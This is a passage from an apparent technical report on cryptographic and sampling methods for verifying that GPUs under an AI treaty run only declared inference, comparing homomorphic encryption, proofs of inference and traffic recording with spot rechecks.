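Encryption also makes the data much larger. With Jayashankar and colleagues' parameters, a full-size ciphertext is about 24 MB and holds 32,768 numbers, which would take 32 KB at one byte each. At that size, Llama 3.3 70B's key-value cache for 4,096 tokens would grow from 0.67 GB to about 485 GB. Kanpak and Unat store the cache in ciphertexts that allow only a few more multiplications, which makes them several times smaller.

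Despite its size, much of this data can't be relied on to keep a prover's memory too full for other work, because the prover can compress it, or delete it and recreate it later. The converted weights of Llama 3 8B would fill 112 TB, but Jayashankar and colleagues found repeating patterns in them and losslessly compressed them to 982 GB. That is still many times the note's memory limit. A cheating prover could also delete the weights completely and convert them again from a public copy. It could recreate the intermediate ciphertexts by rerunning the computation from the encrypted prompt, much as it could with the obfuscated step.

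The evaluation keys are more promising as filler, though no source proposes using them this way. The server needs these public keys, which are made from the secret key, for multiplications, rotations and bootstrapping. In Kanpak and Unat's system they fill 49.6 GiB. They look random, and the prover cannot make new ones without the secret key. It could delete some of the rotation keys and combine small rotations into larger ones, but a verifier with strict deadlines might notice the slowdown. The keys would also leave part of the GPU's memory unaccounted for. Fan and colleagues' system uses at most 58.9 GiB of an 80 GB card, and the remaining 17 GB is enough to train a model with about a billion weights.

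### Speeds reported in 2025 and 2026

Most recent measurements use Llama 3 8B, a smaller relative of the reference model. Reading a prompt takes less time per token than generating text, because the work is spread across the prompt's tokens. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for generation that keeps an encrypted key-value cache.

| System | Model and task | Hardware | Total time | Time per token |
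|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 370 s | 2.9 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 366 s | 2.9 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s | 0.74 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, reading 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s | 0.20 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, generating one token | GPU | Under 100 s | Under 100 s |
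| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, generating one token after 32 | One H100 | 544 s | 544 s |

Jayashankar and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for processing the same 128 tokens without encryption on one H100. Encryption therefore multiplies GPU time by about 12,000 in their system and by about 3,150 in the system of You and colleagues. Fan and colleagues' time may be for weaker encryption. Their modulus is about 2,200 bits long, while Jayashankar and colleagues keep theirs below 1,782 bits to reach 128-bit security with polynomials of the same length.

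Kanpak and Unat's system is much slower partly because its bootstrapping is slow. Unlike the others, it also generates text without the user's help. The server picks each new token under encryption without learning which one it picked. Having the user decrypt and choose each token would save only 2.2% of the server's time.

They also project the running time for Llama 3 70B, which has the same dimensions as the reference model. With all their optimisations, generating one token after a context of 32 tokens takes 15,668 refreshes. At 368 milliseconds each, the refreshes alone would take 1.6 hours, or almost three days with a context of 2,048 tokens. If the faster bootstrapping by You and colleagues could replace theirs, the 1.6 hours would fall to about five minutes.

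Scaling up Yu and colleagues' result gives a similar estimate. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many weights as the 8B model, so each token might take up to 15 minutes. The note's limit is 42 milliseconds, about 20,000 times shorter.

Dedicated chips would not close this gap. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their system with published chip designs on smaller tasks. Eight B200 GPUs roughly matched one design, CraterLake, and took about 4.4 times as long as the fastest, a multi-chip design called Cinnamon. The chip figures come from simulations, and none is for Llama.

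### How much time the linear layers take

These systems also provide a direct test of the note's restriction to matrix multiplications and ReLUs. In most of the breakdowns, matrix products take the largest share of the time, so a model with simpler non-linear steps might not run much faster.

Fan and colleagues run one layer of Llama 3 8B in 11.1 seconds. Multiplying by the public weights takes about half of this time, bootstrapping 21%, attention 13%, rearranging data 11% and normalisation 4%. The activation function takes 0.15 to 0.36 seconds, depending on the precision. *MOAI* (2026) lists 24 seconds per layer for the same model with a single input token. Multiplying by the weights takes 76% of that time, bootstrapping 14% and the activation function 3%.

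Bootstrapping takes about 73% of the time for a GPT-2 token in Kanpak and Unat's system. In Jayashankar and colleagues' system, it would take about 31% of the time, or 115 of the 370 seconds, based on 5,890 refreshes at 19.5 milliseconds each.

Fan and colleagues' layer would run only about one and a half times as fast if every non-linear step and every refresh took no time. The gain could be somewhat larger, because a computation with fewer multiplications in a row can use smaller ciphertexts, which would also speed up the matrix products. Switching to ReLU would not help. The most useful changes would be to softmax and normalisation, because You and colleagues find that long chains of refreshes in those steps limit their system's speed on several GPUs.

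Homomorphic encryption can also compute the products in attention, which the note's restriction excludes. CKKS multiplies two encrypted values directly, so the prover does not have to build these products from ReLUs. Fan and colleagues computed them for one layer in only 0.8 seconds. The method works best for models made of matrix products and smooth, low-degree functions.

### Whether the overhead rules the method out

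A common objection to encrypted containment is that homomorphic encryption takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as the same arithmetic on unencrypted data. The newest figures fall within this range, with reading a prompt near the bottom and generating text higher up.

A CKKS multiplication takes well under a millisecond in Kanpak and Unat's system and handles up to 16,384 pairs of numbers at once, so versions of the argument based on multiplications that take seconds each are too pessimistic. Bootstrapping keeps the running time from doubling with every successive operation, so a model with twice as many layers takes roughly twice as long. Versions based on such doubling are therefore also too pessimistic.

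The overhead is also falling fast. Jayashankar et al. quote an estimate that an earlier system, NEXUS, would take 13,271 seconds to read 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B on four A100 GPUs. The system by You et al. takes 59 seconds on the same number of A100s, over 200 times faster. Much of the gain came from better software and data layouts, so the overhead may not keep falling at that rate.

Whether a 3,000-fold overhead is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone who wanted a few answers from a dangerous AI might be willing to wait a minute and a half for it to read each question. But under a treaty that keeps GPUs running so that people can use them, the same number of GPUs would give users about one three-thousandth as many answers. Turning off 2,999 of every 3,000 GPUs and running the rest without encryption would serve users just as well, and the verifier would have far fewer machines to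 watch.

### Proving that the prover ran the right function

Giving the key holder a proof adds further work, because the proof must cover the encrypted computation, which is thousands of times larger than the plain one. *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, by Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, compares four approaches. General-purpose proof systems can cover CKKS but handle its long polynomials inefficiently. Another approach handles bootstrapping efficiently but doesn't support CKKS. Their own scheme from 2025 supports CKKS, but they leave open whether it is efficient for bootstrapping.

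One difficulty is proving the clean-up step that follows each multiplication of two ciphertexts. The server splits a long polynomial into pieces with small coefficients, and the prover must show that every coefficient is small. The 2025 scheme stored each coefficient in its own polynomial of length N, which took work proportional to N². Proving that the coefficients were small for a single multiplication took 25 seconds on 48 processor threads. Real refreshes contain many such multiplications, but at that speed, proving even one in each of Jayashankar and colleagues' 5,890 refreshes would take 41 hours.

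The newer scheme packs many small numbers into each polynomial, which in theory makes this part about N times faster. Cascudo and colleagues apply it to three networks with 30 inputs and two hidden layers, which square their values instead of applying ReLU. The largest network needs 192 ciphertext multiplications. These proofs, like any proof of correctness, would not establish exclusivity.

A verifier that holds the key and knows the prompt would not need such proofs. It could decrypt the answer privately, run plain Llama on the same prompt and release the answer only if the two agree. It would have to tolerate small differences, because an honest encrypted run sometimes picks a different token from the plain run. Kanpak and Unat saw this at one of 13 prompt lengths they tested on a small model. The check would take the verifier a few thousandths of the prover's time or less. But the verifier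 would then have computed the answer itself and would not need the encrypted one.

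## Proving that the output is correct

If the verifier only needs to know that the output is correct, the prover can see everything, so there is no key to hide and no need for obfuscation or encryption. The note's restriction to matrix multiplications and ReLUs also helps here, because checking a matrix product takes far less arithmetic than computing one.

### Checking a product without computing it

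Suppose the prover claims that AB = C. In a check that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s, the verifier picks a random list r, computes Br, multiplies the result by A, and compares the product with Cr.

For example, let A be the two-neuron layer from the first section, with rows (2, −1) and (1, −4), and let the columns of B be two inputs, (3, 1) and (1, 2). The correct C has columns (5, −1) and (0, −7). With r = (1, 4), Br is (7, 9), and multiplying by A gives (5, −29). Cr is also (5, −29). If the prover had written −6 instead of −7, Cr would be (5, −25) and the check would fail.

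The check can miss an error for some choices of r. For example, r = (1, 0) leaves the second column of C unchecked. But if the verifier works modulo a 31-bit prime and picks each entry of r at random, a wrong C passes with probability at most about one in two billion.

Multiplying two matrices of width 8,192 takes 5.5 × 10¹¹ multiplications. Checking the product takes three matrix-vector products, or 2.0 × 10⁸ multiplications, about 2,700 times fewer.

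When the prover multiplies A by a single list v, as in generating text for one user, the verifier can compute rA once and then compare (rA)·v with r·(Av) for each new v. Each comparison takes 16,384 multiplications, while computing Av directly takes 67 million. The verifier has to keep r secret, because a prover who knew it could choose errors that cancel. For all of Llama's weight matrices, the checks take about 11 million multiplications per token instead of 68 billion, and the verifier stores about 44 MB of random and precomputed numbers. The best masking method described earlier needed 1.4 billion multiplications and 550 GB.

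Freivalds' check also works for the products in attention, since neither matrix has to be known in advance. But the verifier has to compute the non-linear steps itself, as it does with masks, and the inputs and outputs of every product are too much data to send over the note's link. Succinct proofs avoid both problems.

### Sumcheck, round by round

Most succinct proofs for neural networks use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. Every entry of a matrix product is such a sum. For example, the prover might claim that the weights (2, −1, 1, 4) and the inputs (3, 1, 2, 1) have the inner product 6 − 1 + 2 + 4 = 11.

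In round one, both lists split in half, and a straight line joins the halves. The weights become (2 − x, −1 + 5x), which is the first half at x = 0 and the second half at x = 1. The inputs become (3 − x, 1). The inner product of these shorter lists is a quadratic, which the prover sends:

g(x) = x² + 5

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 6 = 11, then picks a random x, say 4. The claim is now that the lists at x = 4, (−2, 19) and (−1, 1), have inner product g(4) = 21.

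In round two, the lists shrink to single numbers, −2 + 21y and −1 + 2y. The prover sends their product:

h(y) = 42y² − 25y + 2

The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 2 + 19 = 21, then picks y = 2, which gives h(2) = 120. Setting y = 2 reduces the two lists to 40 and 3, whose product is also 120.

If the prover had claimed 12 instead of 11, it might send x² + x + 5 to pass round one, since the values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 7, which add up to 12. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, and this one agrees with the true one only at 0. At x = 4 the false quadratic gives 25, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and this continues until no rounds are left. Solberg draws the challenges from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers, so the chance of drawing one where the true and false polynomials agree is negligible.

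The verifier still has to check that 40 and 3 came from the right lists. Each is a weighted sum of the original entries, with weights that depend only on the challenges. Before the protocol starts, the prover commits to the lists by publishing a short fingerprint, typically the root of a hash tree over an encoded copy. It can later prove that each weighted sum matches the committed lists without sending them. The prover derives each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't have to send any challenges.

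For a whole matrix product, the verifier picks a random combination of the rows and another of the columns, much as in Freivalds' check. This reduces 67 million inner products to one of length 8,192, which takes 13 rounds of three numbers each to prove. The prover makes roughly one pass over each matrix, so proving the product takes a tiny fraction of the work of computing it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a prover can chain sumchecks through a whole network, turning the claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input.

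### ReLU in field arithmetic

These protocols work modulo a prime, where numbers have no natural order. Modulo 101, −1 is the same number as 100, so addition and multiplication give the same result whichever one is meant. A polynomial for ReLU would have to be zero on the half of the numbers that represent negatives, so its degree would be at least about half the prime, or about a billion for a 31-bit prime.

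The prover can supply the bits of each value. Suppose the values lie between −8 and 7. The prover adds 8 and writes the result in binary, so 5 becomes 13, or 1101, and −3 becomes 5, or 0101. The first bit is 1 exactly when the value is not negative, so the output of ReLU is that bit times the value. The verifier checks that each supplied b is a bit, using b(b − 1) = 0, and that the bits represent the value plus 8 in binary. These are all simple polynomial equations, but the prover must commit to several extra numbers for every ReLU.

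A lookup table needs less. The parties fix a public table of all valid pairs, such as (5, 5) and (−1, 0), and the prover shows that every pair it used appears there. A common method turns each pair into one number using a random multiplier. With the multiplier 10, (5, 5) becomes 5 + 10·5 = 55 and (−1, 0) becomes −1. If the network used 5 twice and −1 once, the prover shows that

1/(X − 55) + 1/(X + 1) + 1/(X − 55) = 2/(X − 55) + 1/(X + 1)

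at a random X. The left side runs over the pairs used and the right side over the table, with a count for each row. A false pair such as (−1, −1) becomes −11, and no row of the table can cancel its fraction.

The counts are also taken modulo the prime, so a false pair can go undetected if it occurs often enough. Modulo 101, for example, a false pair that occurs 101 times adds 101/(X + 11), which is zero. Solberg's proof for 4,096 tokens makes 108 billion lookups with a prime of about 2.1 billion, so it splits them into 103 groups, each too small for a count to reach the prime.

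Rounding has a similar loophole. To show that half of 7, rounded down, is 3, a prover can give 7 = 2·3 + 1. But 7 = 2·54 + 0 also holds modulo 101, so the verifier needs proof that the answer is small. Solberg adds such bounds to every step so that no equation can hold just by wrapping around the modulus.

Lookups weaken the case for restricting activation functions to ReLU. A smooth function needs a table the same size as ReLU's, so replacing Llama's activation function with ReLU would save little. Most lookups also serve other purposes. Solberg's prover makes about 26 million lookups per token, while the model applies its activation function only about 1.8 million times. Attention needs around five million more at this length, one for each score. Much of the rest goes to rounding and range checks, which a network of matrix products and ReLUs would need too.

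### What the systems measure

Running a model without a proof consists mostly of multiplying matrices, but proving those multiplications accounts for little of the prover's work. Solberg attributes almost all of that work to commitments, lookups and the equations that link values, and puts the number of committed values at about 20 million per token, excluding the weights. Xia and colleagues add that provers use wide integers, while a GPU's fastest units are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

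The earlier results in the table come from zkLLM, a GPU system from 2024, and *zkGPT*, which Qu, Sun and colleagues designed for language models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a finished reply all at once. Generating a reply takes one pass through the network per token, but once the text exists, a single pass over all of it is enough to check every token.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve and mentions verifying compliance with limits on the pace of AI as a possible use. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95. MoE stands for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model. NanoZK and FlashProve-Next come from Wang's *NanoZK* (2026) and Song's *FlashProve-Next*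 (2026).

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token | Proof size | Checking time | Weights hidden | Prover's time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | One A100 | 0.39 s | Under 200 kB | 2.4 s (7B model) | Yes | About 2,400 (estimate) |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU | 0.68 s | – | – | Yes | About 2,700 (estimate) |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU | 0.34 s | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Yes | About 1,400 (estimate) |
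| NanoZK | GPT-2 size | GPU (projected) | About 14 minutes per pass | 83 KB | Over 3 s per layer at width 256 | Yes | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 0.019 s | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | – | Yes | – |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No | 41 to 50, or 90 against faster software |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 0.009 s | 18.8 MB | – | Yes | 70 to 95 |
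| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | One RTX 6000D | 450 s per response, samples only | 8 MiB | 0.01 s | Partly proved | – |

The estimates compare each prover with processing a prompt without a proof, assuming half an A100's peak rate for zkLLM and 10¹² operations per second for the CPU systems. The checking time for zkLLM comes from a rerun in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster check with a weaker, statistical guarantee. The figures for Attestable are a company's own, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes them as alpha results with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

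The systems also prove different things. Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion weights, but computing each token uses only 16.15 billion of them. By default, a FlashProve proof processes 1,024 tokens but checks only the next one. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply by a looser rule. Solberg's proof covers every generated token, where the reply stops, and any random choices, but it doesn't hide the weights or the prompt. Revealing Llama's weights is acceptable because they are already public, but users may not want an inspector to read their prompts.

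Solberg's overhead of 41 to 50 applies to requests that are almost all prompt, with only 16 generated tokens per sequence. Generating text for a single user is much slower than processing a prompt, taking 37.4 milliseconds per token in Solberg's software. Proving a token takes 22.6 milliseconds whether it belongs to the prompt or the reply. Generating and proving a long reply to one user would therefore take only about 1.6 times as long as generating it alone. With 32 users at once, generation takes about 2.3 milliseconds per token and the proof at least 15, so the total is nearly eight times as long as generation alone.

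If proving time scales with the number of weights, a proof for Llama 3.3 70B would take about 34 to 53 milliseconds per token on an H100-class GPU. With the 21 milliseconds that single-user generation takes, the total would be 55 to 74 milliseconds, which is above the note's limit of 42 but far closer to it than obfuscation or homomorphic encryption comes. On a busy server, where the plain arithmetic takes about 1.4 milliseconds per token, the proof would exceed the corresponding limit more than tenfold. Sending the proof over the link would not be a problem, because Solberg's proof comes to about 35 KB per token.

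A verifier with its own GPU may not want the proof, since Solberg's software can process the same 4,096 tokens in 1.3 seconds, much less time than a CPU core takes to check the proof. Proofs are more useful when the verifier has no trusted GPU or when many parties need to check the same answer.

### What specialisation saves

Much of this progress comes from exploiting the structure of a neural network, which general-purpose provers do not do. A general-purpose prover turns a program into a long list of equations, roughly one for each small step, so it does not benefit from the fast way to check a whole matrix product.

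Wang reports that ZKML, which compiles models for a general-purpose proof system, takes about an hour to prove a GPT-2 output on a CPU. zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds on a similar machine, which is about 165 times faster, though this ratio is rough because the two may have processed different numbers of tokens. EZKL, another general-purpose tool, took 19.5 seconds to prove an attention step of width 16, and a machine with 64 GB of memory ran out beyond small sizes. By comparison, GPT-2 has a width of 768 and Llama has a width of 8,192.

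NanoZK keeps a general-purpose proof system but proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes. This cuts the time for an attention step of width 16 to 0.9 seconds, excluding set-up, but the time grows to 184 seconds at width 256. Wang measured complete layers only up to width 128, so the figure for GPT-2 is an extrapolation, which also assumes a 15- to 30-fold speedup from GPUs.

Wang's measurement for the feed-forward part is hard to accept. The time is 6.3 seconds at every width from 64 to 768, because the circuit always has 131,072 rows. At width 768, that part of GPT-2 has 4.7 million weights, so each row would have to cover about 36 multiplications even for a single token. The attention circuit needs about 4 million rows at width 256, even though it has far fewer weights than that.

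Solberg's prover is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than zkLLM, which already uses sumcheck. Some of that speedup comes from a newer GPU, and some from using 31-bit numbers instead of roughly 256-bit ones and from not hiding the weights. Restricting the computation to matrix products therefore makes proving perhaps a hundred times faster than with general-purpose provers, and better engineering accounts for much of the remaining speedup.

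### Whether the remaining overhead is fundamental

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (May 2026) argues that non-linear steps impose a 100- to 200-fold overhead that a better prover cannot remove. The claim rests on a theorem about interactive oracle proofs, in which the prover sends long messages and the verifier reads them in only a few places. Hash-based systems such as Sable are built from such proofs.

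The theorem applies only to the length of those messages, not to the prover's running time or the size of the final proof, which contains only the parts the verifier reads and some hashes. It assumes the prover runs in polynomial time, as every practical prover does.

Guo's main lemma gives a lower bound of order n·C/log p on the length of a proof of n evaluations of a function, where p is the prime and C is the number of logic gates needed to compute the function once. ReLU compares two numbers, which takes about log p gates, so the log p factors cancel and the bound is of order n, or about one number per ReLU. The theorem nevertheless gives n·log p. Guo takes log p to be 128, and this factor accounts for all of the supposed overhead.

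The factor of 128 most likely comes from mixing units. Each number modulo p is log p bits long, so a proof of n numbers has n·log p bits. Guo then divides this by the length of a proof for a matrix product, which is counted in numbers rather than bits. If both lengths were in the same unit, the factor would disappear.

The lemma also has gaps. It doesn't limit the verifier's work, but a verifier that has the inputs and outputs can apply ReLU itself and needs no proof. The argument assumes that a short proof for many evaluations gives an equally short one, on average, for a single evaluation. This doesn't follow, because provers save work by handling many evaluations together.

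Even if the theorem were right, we could conclude little from it about a whole model. The factor would be 31 for Sable, which uses a 31-bit prime, and 64 for FlashProve, which uses a 64-bit one. It would also apply only to non-linear steps. Llama evaluates activation functions and attention exponentials about 23 million times per token at a context of 4,096 tokens. If each evaluation counted as 128 ordinary operations, they would add about 2% to the plain model's 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. Guo instead applies the overhead to the entire computation and concludes that a 10-second task would take about 22 minutes to verify.

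The measurements from November 2026 contradict that conclusion. Solberg's overhead is at most about 90 and FlashProve's at most about 95, even for prompts, which are the hardest case. The measurements don't test the theorem, because they measure time, not message length. Guo's practical advice still has some merit, because once sumcheck makes the matrix products quick to prove, a model with fewer roundings, exponentials and other looked-up values would take less time to prove.

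### Integer proofs and floating-point answers

Most of these systems prove computations done in exact integer arithmetic, but GPUs usually run language models in floating point. Floating point rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may change the order when it serves a different number of users at once. The differences are tiny, but if one changes a token, all later tokens can change too.

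Solberg therefore defines an integer version of the model that specifies every rounding, and the server has to run that version. Its most likely next token matches the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary 8-bit version. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scores 81.8% instead of 83.2%, and on school mathematics problems 88.0% instead of 88.6%. Using more precise numbers in attention would recover over a third of the loss in text prediction, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% to 68% longer.

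Compared with standard 8-bit software, the integer model generates text slightly faster for one user and at 79% of the speed for 32 users, but it takes 2.7 times as long to process 32 prompts. The parties to a treaty could make the integer model the agreed program if they accepted a model slightly worse than the one Meta released.

Song tries to prove the floating-point computation itself. The server runs normally and records the values that pass between steps. Afterwards, the prover commits to this record, and a hash selects random blocks of the computation to check. For each block, the prover shows that the output is within the rounding error that the hardware could have caused. Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so errors do not build up from layer to layer. In tests on millions of blocks and rows of honest computation, no check failed.

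Sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If at least half of the computation is wrong, 51 random samples all miss the errors with probability at most 1 in 2⁵¹. Song uses 51 samples for each of three kinds of step, which leaves a margin in case the prover tries a billion records to find one whose samples miss the errors. But at the default settings, a prover can skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth increases the number of samples about 6.6 times and the proving time by about the same factor.

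Song also doesn't defend against cheats that a commercial provider is unlikely to attempt. In one, the prover replaces the earlier tokens' values with zeros from some layer onwards. This keeps the later steps consistent with each other and could save about 70% of the work on the prompt, though nobody has measured how badly it would damage the answers. Song considers this cheat too exotic to defend against, but a government that wanted to free its GPUs for secret training would have a much stronger motive to try it than a commercial provider.

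### Proofs of training

A prover can also show that it trained a model as declared, but this takes much longer. Each training step includes a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as running the step. Those steps change only a small add-on to the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one step of training a modest image network.

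With an overhead of 1,000, proving half a day of the ReLU retraining considered earlier would take the same thousand GPUs about 490 days.

Liang and colleagues avoid this by proving how well the trained model performs instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations on 512 tokens takes 131 seconds, however long the training lasted. The proof shows how well the committed model predicts the test texts, but not how much computation went into training it or whether the developer trained another model as well.

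### What else the machine did

Proofs of inference have the same limitation. Song points out that a proof shows that the prover has a valid record of the computation, but is "not about which GPU executed what". The prover could compute the answers and the proofs on undeclared hardware and use the declared GPU for training. By supplying random numbers, the verifier can check that a proof is fresh, but not where the prover made it.

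## Accounting for the machine's remaining memory and time

Without obfuscation, a verifier can still come close to establishing exclusivity by accounting for the whole machine. The verifier needs a record of everything the machine sent and received, evidence that the agreed computation explains that record, and an estimate of how much memory and time the computation left unused. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines these checks in a design for rival governments.

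### Recording everything and recomputing a sample

The design works as follows:

1. The parties draw a physical boundary around a group of GPUs, up to a few hundred for inference, and put a tap on every network link that crosses it.
2. The tap sends the verifier hashes of the traffic, while the prover keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover must bring the data behind each one, and a description of the work that produced it, to a sealed room in the data centre.
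4. Computers in the room rerun the work and compare the results. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

The prover can't rewrite the record afterwards, because altered data would have a different hash. The prover also doesn't know in advance which parts the verifier will check.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because each side puts its own computers in the sealed room and a verdict leaves only if they agree. The verifier also doesn't have to trust the GPU that reruns the work, because a small trusted device gives that GPU the inputs but not the claimed output, so a rigged GPU can't simply return the answer the prover wants. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same idea to the tap, using processors that check each other's hashes.

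The rerun should match the original exactly, which is difficult when floating-point results depend on the order of operations. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), which predicts the exact outputs of four types of NVIDIA GPU, the results are repeatable once the verifier knows the type of GPU, the weights, the division of work between GPUs, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the server runs, so the prover has to log one extra number per pass. Exact matching also stops the prover from hiding messages in small differences that the verifier would otherwise have to tolerate.

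The tap doesn't directly detect a training run that stays inside the boundary, because the run sends nothing past it, but the tap does make the run much less useful. On the reference workload, a busy GPU produces about 700 tokens a second, which is a few kilobytes of text, so the verifier could limit each GPU to 1 MB/s without affecting users. At that rate, a 70 GB model would take 19 hours to send out, and the prover would have to explain the traffic. The limit would also make ordinary training across several groups of GPUs impractically slow, because the groups exchange updates about as large as the model at every step. Methods that exchange compressed updates only occasionally would be slowed less.

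The prover might also try to send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to push such hidden channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending 70 GB would take about 18 years.

### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose a share p of the entries in the record are false, and the verifier checks n entries at random. If every check of a false entry exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is

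1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, suppose the record has one entry for each second of a GPU's day, or 86,400 entries. A prover who trains for 1% of the day must falsify 864 entries. Checking 300 entries, or one in 288, catches at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, about 95%.

| Share of the day spent on hidden work | 100 checks (1 in 864) | 300 checks (1 in 288) | 3,000 checks (1 in 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
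| 1% (14 minutes) | 63% | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% (86 seconds) | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% (9 seconds) | 1% | 3% | 26% |

The chance of detection grows over time. With 300 checks a day, a prover who cheats for 0.1% of every day has a 26% chance of being caught on any given day and a 95% chance of being caught within ten days.

The probability of detection depends on the number of checks, not the number of GPUs. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 3,000 checks a day would also have a 95% chance of catching hidden work that used 0.1% of the fleet, although that share is 200 GPUs. Over a year, the verifier would make about 1.1 million checks. To have a 50% chance of going undetected all year, a prover could falsify only about one entry in 1.6 million, equivalent to using an eighth of one GPU.

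The sampling is very effective, but the record may not cover everything. A prover can record secret training as idle time, which leaves nothing to recompute. The verifier has to test idle periods in some other way, or require the prover to fill them with checkable work, such as the certified matrix products described earlier. Cankaya suggests comparing the recomputed work with what the hardware could have done, but doesn't yet give a method.

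False alarms also matter more when there are many checks. If a fault makes one honest check in 100,000 fail, 1.1 million checks a year will produce about 11 false alarms, but the note requires that the verifier never report an honest prover. Ignoring mismatches would let a cheating prover pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

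Sampling also makes succinct proofs more practical, because the prover has to make them only for the entries the verifier picks. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to make a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, Cankaya calculates, 100 GPUs could make about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false. Those 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of the fleet of 200,000, and no verifier-controlled device would need to see the prover's data. The proofs would still not account for idle time.

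### Making each check cheaper

Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original work. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) points out that this removes the benefit of using someone else's server, while checking a sample gives only a probability of detection. Several recent methods reduce the work in each check.

The simplest saving comes from checking a finished reply in a single pass, as DeepProve does. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLM*, estimate that this takes about 1% of the resources used for inference. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the total length, which doesn't measure resource use because the verifier also has to process the reply. The estimate is still plausible for a single user, since checking takes 0.9% as long as inference in Solberg's timings. With 32 users at once, this rises to 14%.

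Wang and colleagues designed their system for an open network of strangers. It assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest and that thresholds calibrated on real hardware can separate rounding errors from cheating. A two-sided treaty has no majority to rely on, but each side could run the same check on its own computers.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces what the prover has to store. For every 32 tokens, the prover records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer, encoded as a polynomial that takes 258 bytes. Storing the whole layer's output for an 8-billion-weight model would take 262 KB. Large values are a good choice because rounding affects them less. The verifier recomputes the recorded values up to 100 times faster than the prover generated the text. In tests on three models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical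 precision, with no false alarms.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* presents a method that avoids rerunning the model. The prover commits to every intermediate value. The verifier picks one output neuron, checks that its value follows from the previous layer, then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check until it reaches the input. For Llama-2-7B, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a proof on the same machine. The data for one path is 3.4 MB, and the verifier checks it in 12 milliseconds.

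This speed comes with a much weaker guarantee. The formal argument covers only a provider that runs a substantially different model and reports its values honestly. If the provider falsifies 1% of the neurons in one layer, a random path has only a 1% chance of reaching one of them. Attempts to forge a convincing set of values failed in the experiments, but security against arbitrary cheating with language models is still an open problem.

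*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes an intermediate approach that also works for training. The prover records the values that pass between blocks of layers, and a secure enclave recomputes only the blocks the client selects.

These checks contribute to exclusivity only when the declared work accounts for nearly all of the machine's memory and time.

### Wiping the memory

A hidden training run has to keep its weights and other data from one step to the next. If the verifier can force the prover to erase everything at regular intervals, the prover has to restart the run each time or send that data out past the tap.

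*Memory Wipes*, by the engineering firm Amodo Design, reports the firm's first tests of such a method, called a proof of secure erasure. The verifier sends a short seed, and the machine fills its memory with hashes, each computed from earlier ones. The verifier then asks for the hashes at random locations and sets a deadline for each answer. The note's check for an idle machine is similar, but its verifier asks for a dot product of the whole memory instead.

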